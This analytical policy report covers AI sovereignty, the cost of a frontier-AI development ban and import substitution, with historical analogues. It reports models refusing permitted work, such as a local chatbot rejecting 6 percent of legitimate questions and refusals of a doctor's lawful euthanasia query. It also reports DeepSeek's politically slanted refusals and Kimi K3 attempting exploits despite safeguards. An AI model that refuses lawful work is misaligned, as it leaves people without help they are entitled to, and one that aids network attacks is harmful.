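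The Data Privacy Framework is still in force. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November, according to Duball (2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who chaired the May hearing, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*).

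In June 2026, the US Supreme Court gave the framework's critics a new argument when it upheld, in Trump v. Slaughter, the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the EU treaties require independent oversight of data protection. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. noyb is the privacy group of Max Schrems, whose cases ended both earlier arrangements.

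American and European officials told Duball's conference audience that the ruling has no practical effect on the framework, though the Commission is still assessing it. Neither side is neutral, since the officials are defending their own agreement and Schrems is preparing another lawsuit against it. Given Schrems's record, a hospital would be unwise to rely on the framework alone. If the court annulled the framework, companies could use Commission-approved standard contract clauses, but they would still have to deal with American surveillance law, which led to the earlier annulments.

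### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments have been much stricter with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers both a hosted service and open-weight models. *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), from the Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB, lists ten countries and territories that had acted against it by April 2025, including Norway, Australia, Taiwan and India. Most restricted its use by government staff or on government equipment. Italy and South Korea also had the app removed from app stores.

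The Czech government banned DeepSeek's services from state administration in July 2025. The legal reasons given by NÚKIB, the country's cybersecurity agency, include a 2017 Chinese law that requires every citizen and organisation to support intelligence work, and a rule that makes technology companies report security flaws to a ministry within two days. Its technical reasons are more specific to DeepSeek. The company's app stored users' conversations in China, sent some device data unencrypted and used outdated encryption elsewhere. Researchers also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories.

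NÚKIB concluded that China would very probably use DeepSeek's products to gather intelligence. It based this on Chinese law, earlier Chinese hacking of the Czech foreign ministry and, in part, classified information. The published warning doesn't document any case of DeepSeek giving Czech data to the Chinese state.

Australian authorities gave similar reasons. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025) cites DeepSeek's extensive data collection and "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law". An American order under the CLOUD Act could also conflict with Australian law, but it would come from a court, and the provider could contest it. Section 702 narrows this difference because it does not require individual warrants.

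*China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in late July to remove DeepSeek's products and published the order in October. The department cited the company's servers in China and possible access by Chinese authorities to sensitive American data. China's foreign ministry objected.

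The Czech rules exempt DeepSeek's open models if an agency runs them locally with no connection to the company's servers. The American order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, apparently even if those products never send data to China. If the concern is data collection, the Czech exemption makes more sense.

### What the remedies protect

Suppliers and governments offer several remedies, which address different parts of the problem.

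| Remedy | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data residency, where a foreign provider stores and processes data in the country | Compliance with rules on where data must be | Orders from the provider's home government |
| A cloud that a local company operates with foreign technology | Data, against most foreign legal demands | Supply of the foreign software and its updates |
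| Encryption keys that the customer holds | Stored files, which the provider can't read | The request while an ordinary hosted model processes it |
| Open weights on domestic computers | Requests, stored data and continued use of the model | Local security failures, and biases from the original training |

OpenAI sells data residency in Europe and Asia. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), notes that Microsoft and AWS also promise to fight orders to suspend European services and to pay compensation for unlawful disclosures. The companies would not need to make these promises if their products put customers' data beyond American jurisdiction.

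France has gone further with locally operated clouds. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs on Google's technology and gives Google an observer's seat with no vote. S3NS took five years to build and obtained France's strictest security qualification in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology but has no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. AWS's European alternative employs only staff in the EU, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower.

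An intelligence agency or a power company can go further and run a cloud with no outside connection. This protects it against remote shutdown as well as data requests, though someone still has to supply it with new software.

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the main "sovereign AI" programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. They found that the products give countries more control over data and computing, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the sellers. Nvidia has helped set up AI data centres in at least 25 countries, and customers that build everything on its chips and software face high costs if they switch. OpenAI adapts its models for national partners but doesn't let them inspect or alter the underlying system. One partner, Iceland, supplied some of its own data as part of its side of an agreement on preserving the Icelandic language.

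The survey relies on public information about a few large companies and doesn't measure how dependent any country has become, but it shows that buyers should ask which risk a "sovereign" product removes. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open models as one way to keep more options without giving up frontier services.

### A public service on local computers

*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a locally run model could replace a large technology company's product. The researchers compared their own chatbot with the one that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services on gov.pt, the Portuguese government's website. Both chatbots search the site for relevant pages and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers used Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 with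 additional training in Portuguese.

The researchers wrote 146 questions to test the chatbot and made a wordier version of each. Most, such as how to report an archaeological find, could be answered from the website. In each set, 21 could not, including one about getting a refund for a tarot reading, and the chatbot was supposed to recognise that it had no answer to these. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 by its similarity to a correct one.

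| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with gov.pt pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| The government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without the pages | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without the pages | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B, a smaller model, with the pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The two leading systems performed almost equally well. The commercial system declined all 61 inappropriate questions, and the local one declined 98 percent of them. The local system also wrongly rejected 6 percent of the legitimate questions as off-topic.

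The scoring may have favoured the local system, because the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model Gervásio was built from. The local system was also slow. With ten Nvidia L40 chips and 500 simultaneous users, some people would have waited up to 89 seconds for about 75 words. With 100 users, the typical wait was 23 seconds. More chips would shorten the wait.

The experiment is good evidence that a government can answer routine questions without sending them abroad. It is weaker evidence about medical notes, which can require harder reasoning and can't be checked against a public website. For those, a hospital might have to choose between a better foreign model and a more private local one.

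### Refusals, values and local law

A developer also decides how its model behaves. A Dutch doctor might ask about the drugs used in euthanasia, which is legal in the Netherlands, and get a refusal that reflects an American company's policy. The doctor's hospital can write instructions for the model, but the developer's rules take priority. The developer can change those rules without asking its customers, as Anthropic did when it returned Fable 5 to the market with a stricter filter.

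Gaps in a model's knowledge of local law are easier to fix. In the Portuguese experiment, additional training in Portuguese raised the score on direct questions by 0.24 points, and supplying the relevant pages raised it by another 0.61. A customer can supply its country's laws to a hosted foreign model, as the government's commercial chatbot already does with gov.pt. The customer has to keep the documents current, and the model can still misread them.

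Values are harder to change because they influence answers that nobody thinks to check. NÚKIB reports that DeepSeek's products refuse to discuss the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square and repeat the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan. Running the weights in Prague would stop the data from reaching China but wouldn't remove that slant. Fine-tuning could reduce it, but only if someone knew what to look for.

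Singh and Sengupta point out that control also has to continue after a model is installed, since updates and links to other services can gradually change its behaviour. Users of open weights decide when to update, while under hosted access the government can at least test each version if it receives access in time. According to *Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the British think tank IPPR, the United States has asked laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

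### What a development ban changes

Most of these problems exist wherever people use foreign models. The doctor's request would take the same route, and the same American laws would apply, whether or not France allowed frontier training. Singh and Sengupta score a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum of its control over data, computing, models, and the values and languages built into them. A development-only ban mainly lowers the score for models. How much that matters depends on the weights, which are a political choice.

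Data protection depends more on who runs a model than on who trained it. If a ban ended Mistral's frontier training, the company could still run its existing models, or foreign open-weight ones, for French hospitals under French law. But France would lose the ability to set a frontier model's behaviour from the start.

Careless drafting could do much more harm here too. A ban that covered deployment would outlaw running models locally, which offers the strongest protection for data. A ban on all fine-tuning would have stopped the Portuguese researchers from making Gervásio. MIRI's cap on further training would allow such work, since a developer could still train an existing model with 70 billion weights on about 240 billion more tokens, or more than two million long books.

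Suppose a tenth of the $51 billion that the $1 trillion economy gains from AI each year involves data too sensitive to send to a foreign provider. If a local open-weight model delivers four fifths of that benefit, keeping the data at home costs roughly $1 billion a year. The ban is responsible for that loss only if the country would otherwise have had its own frontier developer to handle the sensitive work. If the chance of that was 10 percent, the ban's expected share is about $100 million a year.

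## What changes when the country with the leading developers imposes the ban?

If Norway gives up frontier development, it can still import the same models. An American ban would remove the world's largest supplier, and Americans who wanted newer models would have to find another supplier, most obviously China.

### Today's models after a training ban

If the ban covered only training, Americans could keep using existing models. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling access. Imports would start to matter only when a foreign model became better than the best American one, or equally good and cheaper.

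The existing models could still deliver much of the growth that economists expect from AI. The central estimate by Filippucci and colleagues counts only the gains from tasks that a 2023 language model could speed up. American firms that spent ten years learning to use the models of late 2026 could in principle get all of those gains. They would miss the further gains from more capable models, which the estimate doesn't cover.

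The frozen models would also improve a little as products. Developers could move their training chips to inference, which should make answers faster or cheaper, and could keep improving the software that lets a model search files or run code. If developers had already trained stronger models than those on sale, the law would have to specify whether they could release them.

A model that is no longer updated gradually goes out of date. It can look up a new tax rule, but it will handle a new programming language less well than a model trained on it. Light further training would fix some of this if the law allowed it. The security problem is harder to fix, because attackers with newer foreign models could find weaknesses that American defenders miss with their older ones.

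### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put the gap at about six months, according to Axios. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

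Moonshot's Kimi K3 then set off a dispute in July over whether China had caught up with America. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its wins over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi replied that one benchmark can't support such a headline, and estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. Moonshot itself said Kimi K3 trailed both American models overall. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index also placed it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, though ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX.

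*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October. That is compatible with a lag of several months, because scores are close together on tests where all the leading models do well. More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

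### A timeline for catching up

Suppose the United States stops training frontier models on 1 January 2027, with China six months behind. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, they reach the level where American models stopped at the start of July and lead from then on. In January 2028 they sell what American companies would have sold in July 2027. An American who can buy Chinese models is therefore never more than six months behind where they would have been without the ban.

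If AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, as assumed earlier, a six-month delay lowers income by about 0.25 percent, or about $75 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

The result depends heavily on China's pace after the ban. If China is L months behind when the ban starts, and then progresses at a fraction s of the pace American developers would have kept, its models match the frozen American ones after L/s months. From then on, t months after the ban started, American users are behind where they would have been without it by L + (1 − s)t months of progress at the American pace.

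| China's lag at the start | China's later pace | Chinese models catch up after | American users' shortfall after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Unchanged | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| 6 months | A quarter | 24 months | 33 months |
| 9 months | Half | 18 months | 27 months |
| 18 months | Half | 36 months | 36 months |

The last row assumes that the United States widens its lead before it stops development. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington prevents Chinese companies from evading its chip controls and copying American models.

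If China's pace halves, the shortfall of 24 months costs about 1 percent of income after three years, or $300 billion a year, and the loss keeps growing. This estimate may be too high, since part of AI's contribution to growth comes from the spread of existing models. It would be too low if new models added much more than 0.5 points a year to growth.

### Could China keep up its pace?

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier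 and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. If both sites ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, a training run of 10^27 operations would take about a year at Horinger and less than a month at Colossus 2.

Comparing single sites could exaggerate the gap between the countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. But these figures are for electrical capacity, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. In total, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if it smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its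 output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies have made up for some of this by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

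The effects may be substantial. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and may not release it until 2027. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's pace of improvement would halve, as in the second row of the table. But a company that releases less often may improve its models more each time.

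Chinese developers also learn from American models, most directly through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic in February accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, The Decoder reports. One of The Business Times' sources attributes GLM-5.5's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

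It is unclear how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. thezvi thinks that Moonshot distilled Claude but that this explains only part of Kimi K3's performance. thezvi cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) about eight months behind. The best guess for the model as a whole is a smaller gap, which suggests that later training, including distillation, made up some of the difference.

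An American ban would affect Chinese progress most after China caught up. Until then, Chinese developers could keep distilling the American models built before the ban. Afterwards they would have no better models to copy and would have to find out for themselves which expensive experiments work. The assumption that progress would continue unchanged is therefore most doubtful for the period in which Americans would depend on Chinese models.

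There are also reasons to expect faster progress. Training methods keep getting cheaper, which helps developers who are short of chips. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, originally cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent now costs $73. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of chip controls pushed China to develop cheaper methods while the gap narrowed. That history doesn't show how fast China would have progressed without the controls, and for most of that period Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad.

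### Buying from a rival

Chinese developers could replace American ones only if both governments allowed it. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to the Associated Press. The US government was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that month. A Congress worried enough about AI to stop training in the United States might not want American hospitals to depend on Moonshot or another Chinese developer.

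Private users are already willing to try Chinese models. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at about 61 percent of usage among the top models there, up from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024. OpenRouter attracts developers who can switch easily, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies.

Chinese data centres probably couldn't serve the whole American market. Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This wouldn't matter much for models with open weights. American cloud companies could run Kimi K3 on the chips they no longer used for training, without sending customers' data to China. China's shortage of computing power would then limit how fast new models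 appeared, but not how many Americans could use them.

The weights might not stay open, though. Giving them away helps a company in second place win users from the leader. A Chinese developer with the best model and no American competitor would have more reason to charge for it. The Chinese government would also have more reason to control its export, and the United States could then lose access to a model overnight, as its allies did in June.

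Americans would also be importing models with weaker safeguards against misuse than their own had, even if the US had stopped training because it feared dangerous AI. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI.

### American companies abroad

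The replacement supplier could also be an American company operating in another country. If the ban applied only to training on American soil, Google could train its next model in London, and Anthropic could rent a data centre in Malaysia. Leahy and Alfour raise the same objection to a domestic ban on new data centres, naming the United Arab Emirates and China as possible destinations.

Data centres outside the United States and China have room for frontier training. Everlyn and colleagues count about 31 gigawatts of capacity there, and a frontier training cluster of 130 to 180 megawatts would use about half a percent of it, although the cluster would need new chips and strong power connections in one place. American export rules also favour American companies. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison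 Foerster notes that it excludes qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. The rule also abolishes the special export category for model weights, though the Commerce Department showed in June that it can still restrict a particular model by letter.

If the companies moved abroad, American users would lose perhaps some months during the move. The ban would also achieve very little, because the same people would be training the same models elsewhere. To prevent this, a legislature would have to bind American companies wherever they trained their models.

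Even then, the engineers could leave. According to figures cited by Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Many could join or start companies in Toronto or Paris. Those companies would still need chips, which are mostly designed in the United States, so whether a frontier developer emerged in a friendly country would depend largely on US export policy.

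### The dispute over acting alone

ITIF, an American technology think tank, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower costs for families because of risks that remain mostly speculative. He also argues that China would not stop, so the ban would give Beijing a decisive lead without removing the danger.

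The first argument is weaker against a ban on development alone, because American families would keep the models they have and lose only the improvements that arrived late or never. The two arguments also partly offset each other. If China keeps developing models and sells them, American users lose relatively little, but the strategic loss is large. If China slows down because it has lost American chips and American models to learn from, the strategic loss is smaller, but American users wait longer for anything better. The worst case for the United States is that China races ahead and refuses to sell its models.

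ControlAI shares much of ITIF's strategic concern but draws a different conclusion. Leahy and Alfour argue that it would be a "leap of faith" for one side to stop ordinary AI development alone, because rivals would have no reason to reward it. They want each side to be able to check that the other is complying. Anthropic has taken a similar position. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree.

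Some people support slowing down even if China does not, but they write mainly about whether China would catch up and say little about what Americans would then be allowed to buy. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years, then spending six months of it on safety. Under that plan, users would face a six-month delay, but Americans would never need Chinese models because the pause would end long before China caught up.

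tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, consider American companies slowing down together when no deal with China is possible. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

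Slowing foreign AI progress would make a unilateral pause safer but would also make imports a poorer substitute. If Washington cuts off China's access to chips and stops its developers from distilling American models, Chinese models improve more slowly and American users fall further behind where they would have been. If it lets China progress freely, users lose little, but the pause puts the United States at a growing disadvantage. So the government of a leading country can't fully protect both its security and its consumers by acting alone. An importer such as Norway doesn't face this choice, because its ban doesn't affect who leads.

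### Britain, France and the rest

Britain and France could each lose some frontier development under a ban, but neither supplies much of the AI that the other imports. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. If Britain banned frontier training, Google could move DeepMind's share of the work to California, and British hospitals would probably get the resulting models at about the same time as before. After a French ban, French customers would still have access to American and Chinese models.

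If the United States imposed the ban, France or Britain would give up more by doing the same. American companies would stop advancing, so a European developer that is now well behind could reach the frontier by continuing to improve, and its customers might include most of the United States. France, for example, would then give up far more by stopping Mistral than it would today.

The table assumes that only one country bans development and that it can buy from whoever remains. It leaves out military and diplomatic losses.

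| | No frontier developer, such as Norway | One or a few developers, such as France or Britain | The leading country, the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models on sale after three years | Unchanged (judgement) | Almost unchanged (judgement) | 6 to 24 months behind (estimate) |
| Users' yearly loss after three years | None (judgement) | Close to none (judgement) | 0.25% to 1% of income (estimate) |
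| Yearly loss of developers' income | About 0.01% of income (estimate) | Up to about 0.14% of income (estimate) | About 0.06% to 0.4% of income (estimate) |
| Effect on other countries | None (judgement) | Slightly less choice of supplier (judgement) | A delay like the Americans' own (judgement) |

The estimates of developers' income are the roughest. The first two use the invented company with $30 billion in sales, which brought its country $4.75 billion a year. Norway's column is based on a 2 percent chance that a $1 trillion economy would have such a company, and the next column is based on the assumption that a $3.5 trillion economy would certainly have one. For the United States, the lower figure applies the same proportions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's current sales, and the higher one is a 5 percent return on their combined valuation of about $2.65 trillion.

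The range for American users covers only the first two rows of the timeline. If Chinese progress slowed to a quarter of its pace, or if either government blocked the trade, the shortfall after three years would be 33 to 36 months, and the loss would be about 1.4 to 1.5 percent of income. Most of the worldwide loss would fall outside the United States, because about three quarters of the world economy is elsewhere and foreign customers would be waiting for the same models.

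## What happened when countries banned producing other things but kept importing them?

Several countries have banned making a product at home while continuing to import it. In most of these cases, users kept getting the product. Domestic producers often fared worse, and some governments later changed which imports they allowed.

| Case | Forbidden at home | Still legal to import | Later change at the border |
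|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells in Germany | Making cell lines from embryos | Lines made before a cut-off date, for approved research | Parliament chose a later date in 2008 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Running reactors | Electricity from any source | None |
| Genetically modified crops in the European Union | Growing all but one variety | Many approved varieties, as food and feed | None |
| Pork in Britain | Keeping sows in stalls | Pork from farms that use stalls | None |
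| Cosmetics in the European Union | Testing on animals | At first, products tested abroad | The EU banned the sale of newly tested products |

### German stem cells and the cut-off date

Laboratories obtain embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of specialised cell, by destroying embryos a few days old. They can then keep the cells multiplying for years as a "line". Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids using embryos in this way but doesn't mention imported cells. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied for public funding for a project that needed imported cells, and parliament had to decide whether to allow it.

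Taupitz's *The German Stem Cell Act* describes Germany's compromise of 2002. Importing embryonic stem cells was illegal in principle, but researchers could get permission to use cell lines made abroad before 1 January 2002, six months before the law took effect. The embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment and provided without payment. The research had to serve important aims that other methods could not achieve. Importing or using the cells without permission carried up to three years in prison.

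The cutoff date was meant to stop German demand from causing the destruction of more embryos. Without it, a German laboratory could have ordered a new stem cell line in 2004, and a foreign company might have destroyed an embryo to supply it. The date removed that incentive because the company couldn't sell Germans any line made after 2001. Refusing the older lines as well would not have saved the embryos they came from.

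Taupitz doubts that the date saved any embryos. German criminal law already forbade researchers in Germany to take part in making lines abroad, so the date added protection only if a foreign laboratory made new lines on its own initiative, hoping to sell them in Germany. Taupitz considers this unlikely, because demand was worldwide and laboratories could multiply existing lines as much as they liked.

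The harm to German research was easier to see. Laboratories had grown the older lines on layers of animal cells, which made them too risky to use in patients. Suppliers of these lines usually claimed part ownership of any results and access to unpublished data. German researchers couldn't use the newer lines, some of which came without such conditions, so the rule strengthened foreign monopolies. They also risked prosecution if they joined international projects that used newer lines. Taupitz favoured reform, but the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, also reported in 2006 that scientists were avoiding the field.

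In April 2008 the German parliament considered five bills, ranging from abolishing the cutoff date to banning all imports. It voted 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007. This raised the number of available stem-cell lines from 40 to 400, according to UPI's *Germany allows more stem-cell use* (2008). Parliament also limited the law to cells located in Germany, which made foreign collaborations safer.

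The new date was also in the past, so nobody could respond to the vote by making cells for Germany. But a foreign laboratory that had made a line in 2005, when German law excluded it, now gained German customers. Germany had originally promised never to use cells made after 2001, but other laboratories could now reasonably guess that parliament might move the date again. Taupitz thinks this made little practical difference because the German market was too small for anyone to produce cells in the hope of another change.

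Germany's National Ethics Council was divided over moving the date. Some members argued that the move would endorse the destruction of embryos abroad and let Germany profit from procedures it banned at home, according to DW's *Stem Cell Debate*. Another member, Hermann Barth, replied that the 2002 law had been a compromise between protecting embryos and allowing research, and that a later date, still in the past, was consistent with that compromise, DW reports. The minister Annette Schavan similarly defended the change as preserving a "small corridor" for research, according to ENN's *German lawmakers ease limits on stem cell research*. As the old stem cell lines became less useful, parliament could no longer keep both the original date and a workable route for research.

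### Italy's imported electricity

Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and the last reactors closed in 1990. They rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima. Neither vote restricted imports of electricity from countries with reactors.

Net imports covered 15 percent of Italy's 311 terawatt-hours of electricity consumption in 2025, according to Enerdata's *Italian power generation rose by 2% in 2025 to 268 TWh*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Energy, from which countries is the energy imported to Italy?* reports that 43.1 percent of imports in 2024 came from Switzerland and 41.6 percent from France. Both countries run nuclear reactors, but Switzerland also has a lot of hydropower, so these figures don't measure how much of the imported electricity was nuclear.

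The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid (2022) points out that Italy imports electricity mainly because it is cheaper abroad, not because it lacks power stations. The imports are also cleaner than Italy's own electricity. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* estimates that each kilowatt-hour generated in Italy caused 331 grams of carbon emissions, compared with 286 grams for each kilowatt-hour consumed there.

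But Italian buyers still pay more for electricity than French buyers do. Pace, in *Electricity*, puts the average wholesale price in 2025 at €115.9 per megawatt-hour in Italy and €61.1 in France. Over a year's consumption, that difference comes to about €17 billion. That figure doesn't measure the cost of having no reactors, because new ones would have been expensive and Italy could have cut its dependence on gas in other ways. The difference persists because the power lines across the Alps have limited capacity and Italian gas plants often set the price for the whole market.

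Italy also suddenly lost its electricity imports on 28 September 2003, when its connections to neighbouring countries failed after a fault on a Swiss power line. Almost all of the country lost power for hours. Italy has kept importing electricity, and in 2023 imports reached nearly 17 percent of consumption, the highest share since the turn of the century, according to Reuters' *Italy's power imports at highest in more than 20 years, watchdog says*. It depends much more on foreign fuel. Bulman, writing for the OECD, puts imported energy of all kinds at 74 percent of the energy Italy consumed in 2024.

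The import rule has not changed, though in 2025 the Italian government approved a draft law to allow new reactors. Austria, which built a reactor and then voted in 1978 not to switch it on, did try to address imports of nuclear power. Since 2015, Austrian suppliers have had to hold certificates of origin for all the power they sell, and they avoid nuclear ones. This affects which certificates they buy more than where the electricity comes from. An Austrian supplier can buy a certificate from a Norwegian dam while power from a Czech reactor still crosses the border.

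### Modified crops and imported feed

The EU requires separate permission for growing a genetically modified crop and for importing it. It allows farmers to grow only one, a maize called MON810 that produces its own insecticide. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban growing MON810 without proving that it does harm, and most have.

The EU had 69,910 hectares of genetically modified crops in 2022, down 31 percent in a year, according to Inf'OGM, a French site critical of modified crops. That is about 0.03 percent of the 2025 world total of 216 million hectares reported in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Spain has about 95 percent of the EU's area, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025).

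The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year to feed its animals. Most of it comes from North and South America, where farmers grow mainly genetically modified soya. The European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025) announced one new import approval and three renewals for food and feed. ISAAA's *EU Authorizes and Renews Importation of Four GM Crops* (2026) notes that these do not cover growing the crops in the EU.

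The European Parliament has objected to many such approvals. When it opposed the renewal for another maize, T25, the European Commission (2026) pointed out that the decision covered the sale of products made from the maize, not its cultivation. That distinction would not satisfy someone who thinks the food is unsafe, but it makes more sense if the worry is that modified plants will spread in European fields.

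In 2015 the European Commission proposed also letting member states restrict the use of imported genetically modified food and feed. The European Parliament rejected the proposal, partly because European livestock farmers depend on imported feed and because different national rules could have disrupted trade within the EU.

Crop farmers' losses are hard to estimate. Spanish farmers can grow MON810 but planted it on only 16 percent of the country's maize area in 2022, so many apparently don't find it worth the cost. But that figure doesn't show what farmers would have gained from the varieties they couldn't plant.

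Livestock farmers complain instead that approvals take too long. In 2008 the chairman of the British Meat Processors Association asked why Britain could import meat from animals raised on modified feed when its own farmers couldn't import the feed (House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *The English pig industry*, 2009). A country that approves an input slowly can thus put its own producers at a disadvantage while still importing goods made with that input.

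### What the sow stall ban did to British pig farming

In 1991 Britain passed a ban on tethering sows and on keeping them in stalls, which are cages too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn around in. Farmers had until January 1999 to comply, but importing pork from farms that used stalls stayed legal. The government expected compliance to cost the industry about £9 million, because it assumed farmers would have replaced many of the buildings anyway (Hansard (1999)). The magazine Pig World later put the cost at £323 million.

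The industry then shrank quickly:

| | Around the start of the ban | About a decade later |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding sows | 780,000 (1999) | 470,000 (2008) |
| Pig meat produced | 1.155 million tonnes (1998) | 0.739 million tonnes (2007) |
| Share of British consumption produced at home | 84% (1998) | Less than half (2008) |

The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called the early ban "a significant factor in driving many farms out of business". But much of its evidence came from the industry, and several other things went wrong in the same years.

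A slump in world pig prices hurt British farmers in 1998, before the ban took full effect. The pound also rose and Europe had a glut of pig meat, so British retailers bought cheaper Dutch, Danish and German pork, according to Pig World.

Outbreaks of swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 then closed export markets. By 2001 the number of pigs slaughtered for meat was 27 percent below its 1999 level, according to The Pig Site's *What Has Happened to the UK Pig Sector*. Restrictions on moving animals left farms overcrowded, which may have helped a wasting disease spread.

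Feed prices didn't soar until 2007, too late to explain most of the decline. The increase added about 20 percent to production costs that year, when farmers were getting £1.10 a kilogram for pigs that cost £1.44 a kilogram to raise. Danish and Dutch farmers also paid more for feed, so the increase better explains why British farmers lost money than why they lost customers to those competitors.

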